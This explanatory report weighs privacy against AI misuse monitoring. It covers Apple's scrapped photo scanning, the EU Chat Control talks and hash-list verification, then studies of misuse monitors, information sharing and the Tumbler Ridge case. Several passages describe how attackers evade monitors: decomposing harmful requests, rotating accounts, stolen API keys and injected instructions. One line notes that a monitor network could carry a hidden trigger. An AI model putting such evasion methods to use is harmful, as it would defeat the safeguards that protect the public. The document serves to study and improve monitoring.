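Apple had anticipated several of these objections, so its design required hashes from two jurisdictions, a minimum number of matches and human review. Its servers would also have checked matching images using a second, secret hash, and users could have avoided the check by turning off iCloud Photos.

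Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best talent in the field, but they weren't persuaded. They argued that the two-jurisdiction rule would fail if two friendly governments cooperated, and asked what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. They also doubted that Apple could resist pressure to relax its rules. Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

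Apple postponed the launch after researchers published attacks on NeuralHash, then abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to a post listed in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. This ended the main public test of whether a company could keep its promises about such a list.

Apple kept another feature it had announced at the same time, which warns children about nude pictures in their messages. Abelson and colleagues thought announcing the two together might have confused the public debate. Warning the person using the phone raises fewer concerns than reporting to the company, although the original version of the feature would also have notified the parents of children under 13.

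### The European Union's proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse material, widely known as "Chat Control", that included scanning encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a version that didn't explicitly require companies to scan all private messages. Critics quoted by Tsai say it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily", by rewarding those that do or penalising those that don't.

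A temporary EU law, adopted in July 2026 and valid until 3 April 2028, allows companies to scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

The negotiators must now decide on permanent rules. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) described the central dispute in June as whether companies may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspects. The European Parliament favours searching specific users for known images only, with a judge's approval.

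*歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the negotiations, summarises a German diplomatic cable from November that sets out the governments' positions. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending sexual abuse. Others would allow searches only for known and new images, or only for known ones.

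The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private messages. In *Chat Control 2*, Alexandersson (2026) reports that the country chairing the Council had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules, but on 1 December a leaked proposal showed that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, wanted to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the section on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning.

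As of early December 2026, there was no deal. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary law will still apply until April 2028.

#### What each side says

Stefan von Raumer, the bar association's president, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. The association wants scanning limited to specific suspects and ordered by a judge, with lawyers' communications protected. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

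Supporters emphasise that scanning could help children. The Internet Watch Foundation says matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. A coalition of children's advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild, wants a permanent legal basis for detecting all forms of online child sexual abuse, including grooming. The Commission says legal uncertainty has kept some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

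In the negotiations, a Spanish delegate mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. This is good evidence that the material is circulating, but it only weakly supports scanning private messages, since an outside group could find the videos. Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, says the Commission's own evaluation didn't clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate.

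These replies explain why someone might want to scan, but they don't address the fear that an operator will secretly misuse the system. To answer that fear, supporters need a way for outsiders to check the system.

### Proving facts about a hidden list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three ways for the public to check a system like Apple's without seeing the list. It divides the problem into trust in the list and trust in the software that uses it.

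The operator can prove that specific outside organisations have approved the list. If a child safety charity and a civil liberties group both had to approve it, a government that wanted to add a protest photo would have to deceive or pressure both. The proof doesn't show that the organisations were right to approve the list. Reviewers can also approve a genuine abuse image without noticing that someone has altered it to have the same hash as a lawful picture.

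**Proof that a lawful picture is absent.** The small numbers from Apple's design illustrate the idea. Apple's secret is 7 and a protest photo's hash is 5, so the photo's entry would be 7 × 5 = 35. Apple publishes 35 for this one photo and proves that it used its real secret to calculate it. Everyone can then see that the table on their phone holds a different number, such as 42, in that place. They learn that the photo isn't listed, but nothing about what is. (In the real system, publishing this result wouldn't give away the secret.)

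The proof covers only pictures that someone asks about, so, as Teague and Cohney point out, it doesn't solve the whistleblower problem. The public can't ask about a leaked photo it has never seen, and a newspaper that asked would reveal that it had the photo. It is also hard to prove that no similar hash is on the list, so a cropped copy of a cleared picture might still match.

The third protocol eventually notifies users if the system wrongly matched their content, a mistake they might otherwise never hear about. But the notice comes after the match, so someone else may already have seen the picture. It also presumably wouldn't help a person whose protest photo correctly matched an entry that should never have been on the list.

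Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and efficient, but acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve either kind of trust. Teague and Cohney similarly say that private set intersection (PSI), the technique behind Apple's plan, has very strong security guarantees, but that these don't extend to the data people put into it.

### Public logs of the code

Ensuring that a list contains only the items it is supposed to is little use if the program that scans for them can secretly do something else. Abelson and colleagues describe how French and Dutch police took over the update server of Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, and used it to send users a doctored version that made their messages easy to intercept.

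A code transparency log makes this kind of secret update harder. It works as follows:

1. The company adds a hash of each new version of its program to a public log.
2. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log.
3. Outsiders save that final hash. If anyone later changes or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches the saved copy.
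4. A user's device refuses any version that isn't in the log. Because of the pairing, it needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a version is among a million entries.

If Encrochat's phones had enforced such a rule, the police would have had to log the doctored version where others could notice it. Outsiders also need to compare the final hashes they receive with one another, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show one log to a target and another to everyone else.

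The log can prove that every device accepts the same published versions, but not that the program is harmless. Experts still have to inspect the code and may miss something. Abelson and colleagues retell an anecdote in which a US government scientist hid traps in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines, and an elite National Security Agency team couldn't find them.

For a program on a company's server, the log has to be paired with remote attestation, which shows which version is running. Apple and Google already do this in some of their AI services.

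Checking a misuse monitor's code also leaves a gap if the monitor loads its blocklist or instructions separately. The company could log a hash of those files too, which would reveal each change but not what changed. If the monitor is an AI model, even publishing it might not let outsiders verify what it does, because someone can train a neural network to respond to a hidden trigger that people can't find by reading the network like ordinary code.

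### What auditors can check

Unlike the public, auditors with legal permission could compare the hashes with the original abuse images, inspect the records of who added each entry, and read the code. Abelson and colleagues say governments would need to create a legal exemption for this work, as many already do for the organisations that compile the lists. Apple suggested that an outside organisation might verify its list but never named one.

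An audit is good at finding errors and weak controls, but it describes the system only as the auditors saw it. The operator could change the list the next day. A log of later changes would at least let outsiders see when a new audit was due.

The value of an audit also depends on what it covers. The audit of Clio, for example, left out Anthropic's internal safety runs.

Regular statistics can reveal problems that neither a proof nor a one-off inspection would find. According to Alexandersson, companies that scan messages under the EU's temporary law must publish their hit counts, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027. The figures will show how often the companies admit mistakes, but they may leave out innocent people whose cases nobody corrected.

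### When one side of the conversation is a machine

The European campaigns concern messages between people, which a messaging company only delivers. An AI provider is a party to the conversation, so scanning on its own computers doesn't give it access to a conversation it couldn't already read. This weakens the comparison with wiretapping.

The provider's own product may also cause the harm. A messaging app adds no knowledge when two people use it to discuss making a weapon, but a chatbot might write the instructions. No one calls it surveillance when a pharmacist refuses to sell a poison, and an AI provider has a similar reason to check what its model is about to supply.

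Ronald Rivest, one of the 14 critics of client-side scanning, is also on the team behind SecureDNA, which helps manufacturers check what they are about to make.

But refusing a request is different from reporting the person who made it, because a refusal can take effect within the conversation and leave no record. Once a provider stores the prompt, shows it to staff or contacts the police, all four of the critics' arguments apply. OpenAI has already made referrals to law enforcement.

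Abelson and colleagues, who criticized scanning a year before ChatGPT appeared, judged privacy by whether people intend a system to be a private space, regardless of the technology behind it. By that test, a confidential conversation with a chatbot could deserve protection even though it takes place on a company's servers.

Some prompts also contain other people's messages. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, the monitor may scan messages from friends and colleagues who never chose to share them with an AI provider.

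Outside checks are harder to apply to prompts than to photos. An operator can prove that a particular picture isn't on a list, but a classifier that judges meaning has no list to check. Outsiders could send it lawful prompts about protests or trade unions to see what it flags, but ordinary ChatGPT users would notice only a refusal, not a silent flag. Business customers who receive their own alerts could learn more, as long as the system sends them every alert.

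Stronger privacy can make the critics' case more relevant. If a model runs on a person's own phone or in sealed hardware, the provider can't normally see the content. A monitor added to the model would search that content and report what it found, which is essentially what Apple proposed to do with photos.

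## How much detection is lost when the monitor sees less

A monitor that sees less will miss some misuse, but people disagree about how much. Anthropic's case for storing prompts depends on the loss being large, at least for its strongest models. Supporters of private list checks and private totals think a provider can learn much of what it needs from far less data.

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue for linking requests, but neither says in its announcement how many attacks it missed by checking requests one at a time, or how many more its new system catches. The most useful numbers come from researchers who tested monitors on artificial attacks.

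### What each technique can find

The table compares the techniques on the five kinds of dangerous pattern. "Used" means providers report using the method on real prompts. "Simulated" means the published results come from artificial attacks. "Elsewhere" means the method works on other data, such as web links or passwords. "Possible" means the method could work in principle but has no well-known published test on AI misuse.

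| Dangerous pattern | Stored prompts that staff can review | Each request checked alone, then deleted | Linked records that only software reads | Private list checks | Private totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed string, such as a phishing address | Used | Used | Used | Elsewhere | Possible |
| The meaning of one conversation | Used | Used | Used | No | No |
| One user's conversations taken together | Used | Possible, with a running score | Used, but only simulated results | Possible, by counting matches | No |
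| Several accounts working together | Used | No | Simulated | Possible, if they share a listed item | Possible, if the group is large |
| Misuse spread over several companies' models | Used, with tips from outside | No | Possible, if the companies share records | Possible, if a listed item appears at each company | Possible, but only as a total |

It isn't clear how well software-only review would find groups of accounts when each customer holds its own records. To find an attacker who uses stolen keys from two customers, the software would have to compare records from both. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes clear in its announcement whether its system can make that comparison.

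### One dangerous conversation in a million

When misuse is rare, even a low error rate causes problems, as it does in scanning private messages. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
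| 100 dangerous conversations | 99 | 1 |
| 99,999,900 harmless conversations | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is real. At one minute per flag, a single reviewer would need more than 40 weeks to check them all and would read about 100,000 harmless conversations. Better recall would hardly help, since the classifier misses only one dangerous conversation. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

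A second check helps a great deal. If a slower, more capable model reread every flagged conversation with the same error rates, it would clear all but about 100 of the harmless ones and keep 98 of the dangerous ones, so about half of the remaining flags would be real. In practice, a second model would probably do worse, because things that confuse one model, such as a poisoning scene in a novel, tend to confuse the other. But the provider would have to automate most of this sorting anyway, so giving up human review at this stage loses less than it might seem.

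The provider could also wait for several flags from the same user before acting. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million users, with 10 conversations each, and the threshold is three flags. If the errors were independent, an innocent user would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of reaching three, so only about one innocent user would. This requires a tally for each user but no stored text. However, the errors may not be independent, since a toxicologist might set off the classifier every day. An attacker who needs only one dangerous conversation would also never reach three flags.

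Academic tests of monitors use much higher false-positive rates than 0.1%. Two of the main studies from 2026 report results at 1.47% and at up to 10%. On 100 million conversations, those rates would produce about 1.5 million and up to 10 million false flags. Providers' own classifiers may be far more accurate, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave no error rates when they announced their monitoring systems. Anthropic did estimate how often Fable 5 would redirect requests, but that figure combines correct and mistaken interventions.

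### Exact words and similar meanings

Exact matching produces few accidental false matches, because two different strings almost never share a full hash. But a match doesn't show why someone sent the string. Many people who paste a phishing address into a chatbot are probably asking whether it is safe to open.

Exact matching also misses anything changed after it was listed. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Hashes of the old files would not have matched the new versions.

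Other groups in the same report reused text, which makes matching easier. Some propaganda operations gave Claude nearly identical instruction files across hundreds of sessions. An operator in Kenya used one template for both political posts and shop advertisements. Once investigators find such a text, they can look for it in other accounts. Changing a single comma would change the whole file's hash, but hashes of shorter passages would still match wherever the text stayed the same.

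To catch rewording, a monitor can compare meanings instead, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those Clio uses to group conversations. For *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works this way and had six people attack it for two months. The attackers knew how it worked and could see its scores.

Changes in vocabulary could scatter one campaign across several groups of conversations and delay its detection. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in the monitor's memory too long and cause many false positives. In response, the team compared each request with several nearby groups instead of one and removed duplicates from the stored evidence.

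Any monitor that groups conversations by similarity needs a rule for how similar they must be. A strict rule splits a misuse campaign whose requests are reworded into groups that seem unrelated, while a loose rule mixes in innocent people working on the same subject.

Matching by meaning also leaks more information about users, as the similarity hashes in Google's FLoC proposal did. Embeddings are designed to preserve meaning, so anyone who holds a collection of them can work out which users discuss similar things.

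### Judging requests one at a time

Before detonating a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a man asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the case as an example of misuse that consists of separate, less alarming questions. In the paper's own tests, which split harmful biology questions into smaller ones, classifiers detected the parts much less reliably than ordinary jailbreaks.

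#### Remembering one user's sessions

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a monitor gains by remembering a user's earlier sessions. They simulated attackers who pursued a harmful goal, either phishing or making an incendiary weapon, through separate sessions that each looked harmless. They then compared three monitors based on the same AI model:

| What the monitor uses | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
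|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from the user's history | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| A checklist of what the user has obtained so far | 75.0% | about 95% |

In Magnet, the checklist method, experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model marks which components the user has obtained. The marks carry over between sessions, and the monitor flags the user once they have obtained enough of the components for any one attack.

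A provider could keep such a checklist and delete the conversations. The checklist would still reveal something about the user, but much less than full transcripts. However, it covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. If a new kind of attack appeared, the provider couldn't search the deleted conversations for its components.

Linking sessions may also have produced more false alarms. The percentages fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 other cases, made up of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. If those were the sizes, judging each session on its own caught 75 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 other cases, while the checklist caught 126 and wrongly flagged 6. The difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance. The simulated attackers also used one account each and didn't adapt to the monitor, so the test provides little evidence about attackers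 who use several accounts or change their behavior to avoid detection.

#### Comparing different accounts

An attacker with several accounts can avoid building up a record on any one of them. Brown and Bhargav's team designed a monitor for this problem that scores each new conversation and groups it with similar ones from all users. When a group accumulates enough suspicious evidence, a language model examines its conversations together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests, but it has to store suspicious conversations from many users.

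The team hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each of the attacker's, the linked monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With 10 harmless conversations for each of the attacker's, the linked monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2%, depending on its settings, and the unlinked monitor caught 75.0% at a similar false-positive rate.

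Linking can also reduce wrongful refusals. In the test with more harmless traffic, the linked monitor caught 85% of campaigns while wrongly refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The unlinked monitor had to refuse 9.0% to catch as many. However, linking requires storing more data, which carries its own risk for innocent users.

These results support Anthropic and OpenAI's claim that linking helps. In the larger test, it caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100, but Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The provider in the earlier example has a million conversations for each dangerous one, about 10,000 times the ratio in the larger test.

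Linking also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. The testers tended to reuse variations of the same attempt, even after switching accounts, so as related activity accumulated, the monitor flagged their requests more often.

#### More text and better instructions

More context can also help within a single conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work, allowing each monitor to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78.4% of attacks split into harmless-looking steps, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%.

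However, the monitor with the full history often flagged attacks too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. Its first flag came at the right time in 16.6% of attacks, compared with 33.4% for the monitor that saw single messages. When the researchers told the full-history monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead of the overall intent, it caught 94.3% of attacks and got the timing right in 43.3%.

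The monitor's instructions mattered even more when the harmful request came from a message hidden in an email or web page rather than from the user. When instructed to look for harmful intent, the full-history monitor was barely better than chance at telling these attacks from harmless transcripts. When instructed to judge the agent's actions, it separated them almost perfectly. A provider that stores everything could still miss an attack if it gives its monitor the wrong instructions.

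One AI model wrote almost all of the messages in these transcripts, so the results may differ for real users' conversations. Pramod and colleagues also cite research in which monitors looking for sabotage by AI agents often did better when they saw less.

### How providers found real campaigns

Providers' threat reports describe real misuse, but only the misuse that the companies found. Of the nine propaganda operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company found seven through its own detection systems or investigations. The other two leads came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, which reported an operation in the Central African Republic, and from OpenAI, which reported one in Kenya.

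Five of the nine operations used a single Claude account. A monitor that followed each user over time could in principle have found these without comparing accounts. An operator in Bangladesh, however, rotated through 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines, so the record of any one account would have shown only part of the work. Single-account operations may be overrepresented among the cases, since they are probably easier to find.

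Some of the best evidence came from outside Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Investigators connected the sites to one operator's account partly through their shared web hosting.

Stolen credentials make even a complete record of one customer hard to interpret. A hacker who targeted European political parties used only stolen API keys for a month, switching between them and blending in with the owners' traffic. Google Cloud reports that criminals also use automated systems to register and rotate accounts, so a suspicious account may have very little history.

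OpenAI's cases vary in the same way. Its February 2026 report describes how a single account, linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, revealed a large covert propaganda effort. Its June report covers a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that asked in Chinese for social media posts written as if by Americans, as part of a campaign against US data centres. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, had used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. OpenAI's records would contain those prompts but not the videos.

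These cases show that providers catch misuse at every level, from one account to several companies, but not how much they would have missed with less access. Anthropic attributes most of its propaganda cases to "internal detections" or "internal investigations", which could mean anything from one flagged request to weeks of reading stored conversations.

### Six conversations in a noisy count

A provider that sees only totals can detect a dangerous group only by the change it makes to a total. Suppose users have 40 conversations a week about an uncommon piece of laboratory equipment. If six people planning an attack each have one more conversation about it one week, the true count rises to 46.

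The provider adds noise to the count for differential privacy, and a lower ε means more noise. It wants an alarm that goes off by mistake in no more than 1% of ordinary weeks. The table shows how well the alarm would work if the count were exactly 40 in every ordinary week.

| Privacy setting | Typical error in the count | Alarm goes off at | Chance of an alarm in the group's week |
|---|---|---|---|
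| No noise | 0 | 41 | 100% |
| ε = 1 | 1.4 | 45 | 90% |
| ε = 0.1 | 14 | 80 | 1.8% |

With an ε of 0.1, the alarm is almost useless, and no other design could do much better. Adding one conversation can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely, so adding six can make it at most 1.105⁶, or about 1.8, times as likely. This limit is the same whether the six conversations come from conspirators or from patients with a rare disease. An alarm that goes off in 1% of ordinary weeks can therefore go off in at most about 1.8% of weeks that include the conspirators' six conversations.

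Real counts also vary from week to week. If 40 were only the average, chance alone would typically move the count by about six in either direction, as much as the group does. The provider could then easily miss the group even without added noise.

A minimum group size can hide a small increase completely. If the provider sees only topics with at least 50 conversations, a rise from 40 to 46 won't appear. Totals work much better for detecting large waves of misuse. An extra 80 conversations in a week would set off even the alarm with an ε of 0.1 about 99% of the time.

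Some methods look for changes in the mix of traffic instead of counting topics. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole batches of queries with a sample of harmless ones to detect model extraction, in which someone copies a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. According to the paper, earlier tests usually included only users who were entirely harmless or entirely hostile, whereas a provider's traffic mixes the two.

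Small groups of accounts are also hard for these methods to detect. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers accounts that work together while each sends a normal number of queries. It tests 50 such accounts in populations of 101 to 364, where they make up 14% to 50% of the total. Among 100,000 accounts, the same 50 would be just 0.05%, so a detector that succeeds in the study could still fail at a large provider.

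### Errors that no reviewer sees

Suppose a bank's employees have a million conversations with a model each month. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bank would receive about 1,000 false alerts a month, or 33 a day. If misuse were as rare as in the first example, it would also receive about one real alert.

With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank can have its own staff sort through these alerts. The system entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

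The bank can dismiss a false alert, but Anthropic may never learn that it was false, so the classifier may keep making the same mistake for everyone. OpenAI lets customers share material when they appeal, but they have little reason to do so for an alert that had no consequences.

Providers can find some of a monitor's errors without reading customers' prompts. They can have people attack a test version of the monitor, or they can study summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic did with Clio. But testers may not think of every innocent use that a classifier could wrongly flag, and summaries of large groups of conversations can leave out rare uses.

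AI models can do some of the reviewing, but they don't always agree. Pramod and colleagues used them to mark the point in each transcript where the agent first committed to something harmful. When the researchers checked 40 transcripts with different models, the models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

In the same study, most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, although some providers would want to know that a user had made a harmful request. A reviewer could read the conversation and decide whether the flag matters, but a safety signal that gives only a category and a severity might look the same whether the model had helped or refused.

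Missed attacks are harder to correct than false alarms, because they produce no alert for anyone to investigate. A provider can find some by rescanning stored text later, as Anthropic did with its vendors' transcripts. If the customer holds the text, the provider's software can rescan it only until the records expire, and only while the customer gives it access.

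## What regulators and other companies could learn without reading prompts

A provider that catches someone planning an attack can close the account, but the person can open another with a competitor. People who disagree about storing prompts also disagree about whom the provider should warn and how much it should tell them.

A warning from one company to another might contain only the hash of a file, which lets the recipient recognise the same file. A longer warning might add the user's email address, a description of what they were doing, or the conversation itself. The extra detail helps the recipient judge whether the danger is real, but it exposes more about a person who may be innocent.

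### Where a banned user can go

A central reporting system could warn other developers about people who switch models after a ban, as de Mello Barreto argues in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Some non-profits already collect AI incidents from the news, but providers also know about failed attempts and suspicious users that never make the news.

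Even a complete central system would miss people who download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no provider checks the prompts.

### What AI companies tell each other

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

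- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, including possible attackers and technical traces of their activity
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its misuse monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws in the first year. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures and doesn't name any attack it stopped.

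A company can pass on a jailbreak without saying who tried it or what else that person asked, so this kind of sharing exposes little about users. Information about possible attackers is more sensitive. Companies could use private set intersection (PSI) to compare their lists of banned accounts, but neither description from the Forum mentions private matching.

Rivals have also cooperated to protect their own products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect competitors who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Each company loses money when its models are copied, so this cooperation doesn't show that they would work as hard to warn each other about a fraudster.

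Companies also share some warnings outside the Forum. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the operations described in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

The US government has been slower to set up a channel of its own. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing centre. In February 2026 it was still in development, and an official said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). That summer the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury. CyberScoop describes its early work as collecting reports of software vulnerabilities and deciding which to fix first, which doesn't require reading anyone's prompts. *Before the Next Mythos Moment*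 (Hersman, 2026) argues for a dedicated centre for AI threats.

### Shared lists of abuse and terrorist material

For years, social media companies have shared warnings about users and files. Lantern, the child-safety programme that OpenAI has joined, had 31 participants in 2025, including three financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts nearly 1 million signals that year, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

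These figures show that companies act on each other's warnings, but not how often the warnings were right. A single signal may also lead to several actions, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a success rate.

Lantern's participants exchange signals through a database built on ThreatExchange, a platform run by Meta. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, says the signals can include hashes, web addresses, common phrases and basic information about a user. They are meant to supplement each company's own moderation. Lantern limits exposure by sharing only selected details. It does not use cryptography to hide non-matching entries, so participants can read what others have shared.

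Joining Lantern is easier than taking part in it. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* describes a 2026 event where nine companies worked on Lantern and three connected their software to it for the first time. A small AI company might have nobody to build that connection.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar exchange for terrorist material. Members add hashes of images and videos to a common database, and each decides how to respond to a match. Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

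After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people edited and reposted the video so often that Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. A shared list of hashes is useful, but keeping up with small changes to the material takes work.

Terrorist material is also harder to list fairly than child abuse images. A newspaper and a recruiter might post the same video, and its hash would be the same in both cases. A Canadian bill now before Parliament exempts terrorist content that someone shares for a legitimate purpose such as journalism, education or art. Its exception for child abuse images is narrower because the material must also pose no undue risk of harm to children.

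Both precedents transfer best to files that people upload to a chatbot, not to plans they describe in their own words.

### When to call the police

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The attacker also died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

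In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

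OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer someone who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. If a company can miss a returning user in its own records, matching banned users between companies will probably be even less reliable.

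The case is a poor argument for storing more prompts, because the monitor worked and a person reviewed the account. The failures were in judging whether to make a call and in searching for a second account. But the case shows that a reviewer may need to know a lot. Someone who received only a safety signal such as "violence, severe" would have had even less basis for deciding whether an attack was likely.

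BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution when Canadian ministers raised the possibility of a new law in response. A lower threshold for referrals will catch more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction. It isn't yet clear whether OpenAI's referral of the Brazilian farmer prevented a murder or put an innocent man in jail, and a count of referrals wouldn't show which.

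If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's policy is to try to contact the user's parents first. Altman wrote that the company would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

In September 2026, British Columbia took the dispute to court by suing OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had declined to give the provincial government the conversations, although O'Leary says it shared the second account with law enforcement. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

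### What the law requires

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they find it. They must also preserve what they report for a year, so zero data retention (ZDR) can't cover it. This duty is why OpenAI's ZDR terms make an exception for flagged images.

The same law doesn't require companies to look for the material. This matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government made a company search its users, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. De Mello Barreto quotes a federal appeals court that upheld the current rule because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

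A similar law for dangerous AI use would have the same weakness. A company that must report whatever it finds may decide not to look. It could also run its models on users' devices, or someday under encryption, and then have nothing to report.

#### Records like a bank's

As an alternative, de Mello Barreto considers requiring AI companies to keep certain records. US banks have had to keep such records since 1970 to help the police detect money laundering. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and the law covered specific kinds of transaction.

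Chatbot conversations can reveal far more than a bank statement. In 2018 the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to records of where a person's phone had been, even though the phone company held them. If courts extend that reasoning to chatbots, a law requiring providers to store everyone's conversations might be unconstitutional. Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't face this problem because the company imposed it by contract.

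De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that might make a narrower law acceptable. Software would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. Companies couldn't send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would delete the records after a set time unless a warrant required otherwise. The police couldn't use the data for lesser crimes, an independent board would watch for expansion, and users could sue over improper access.

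#### Reports after serious harm

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

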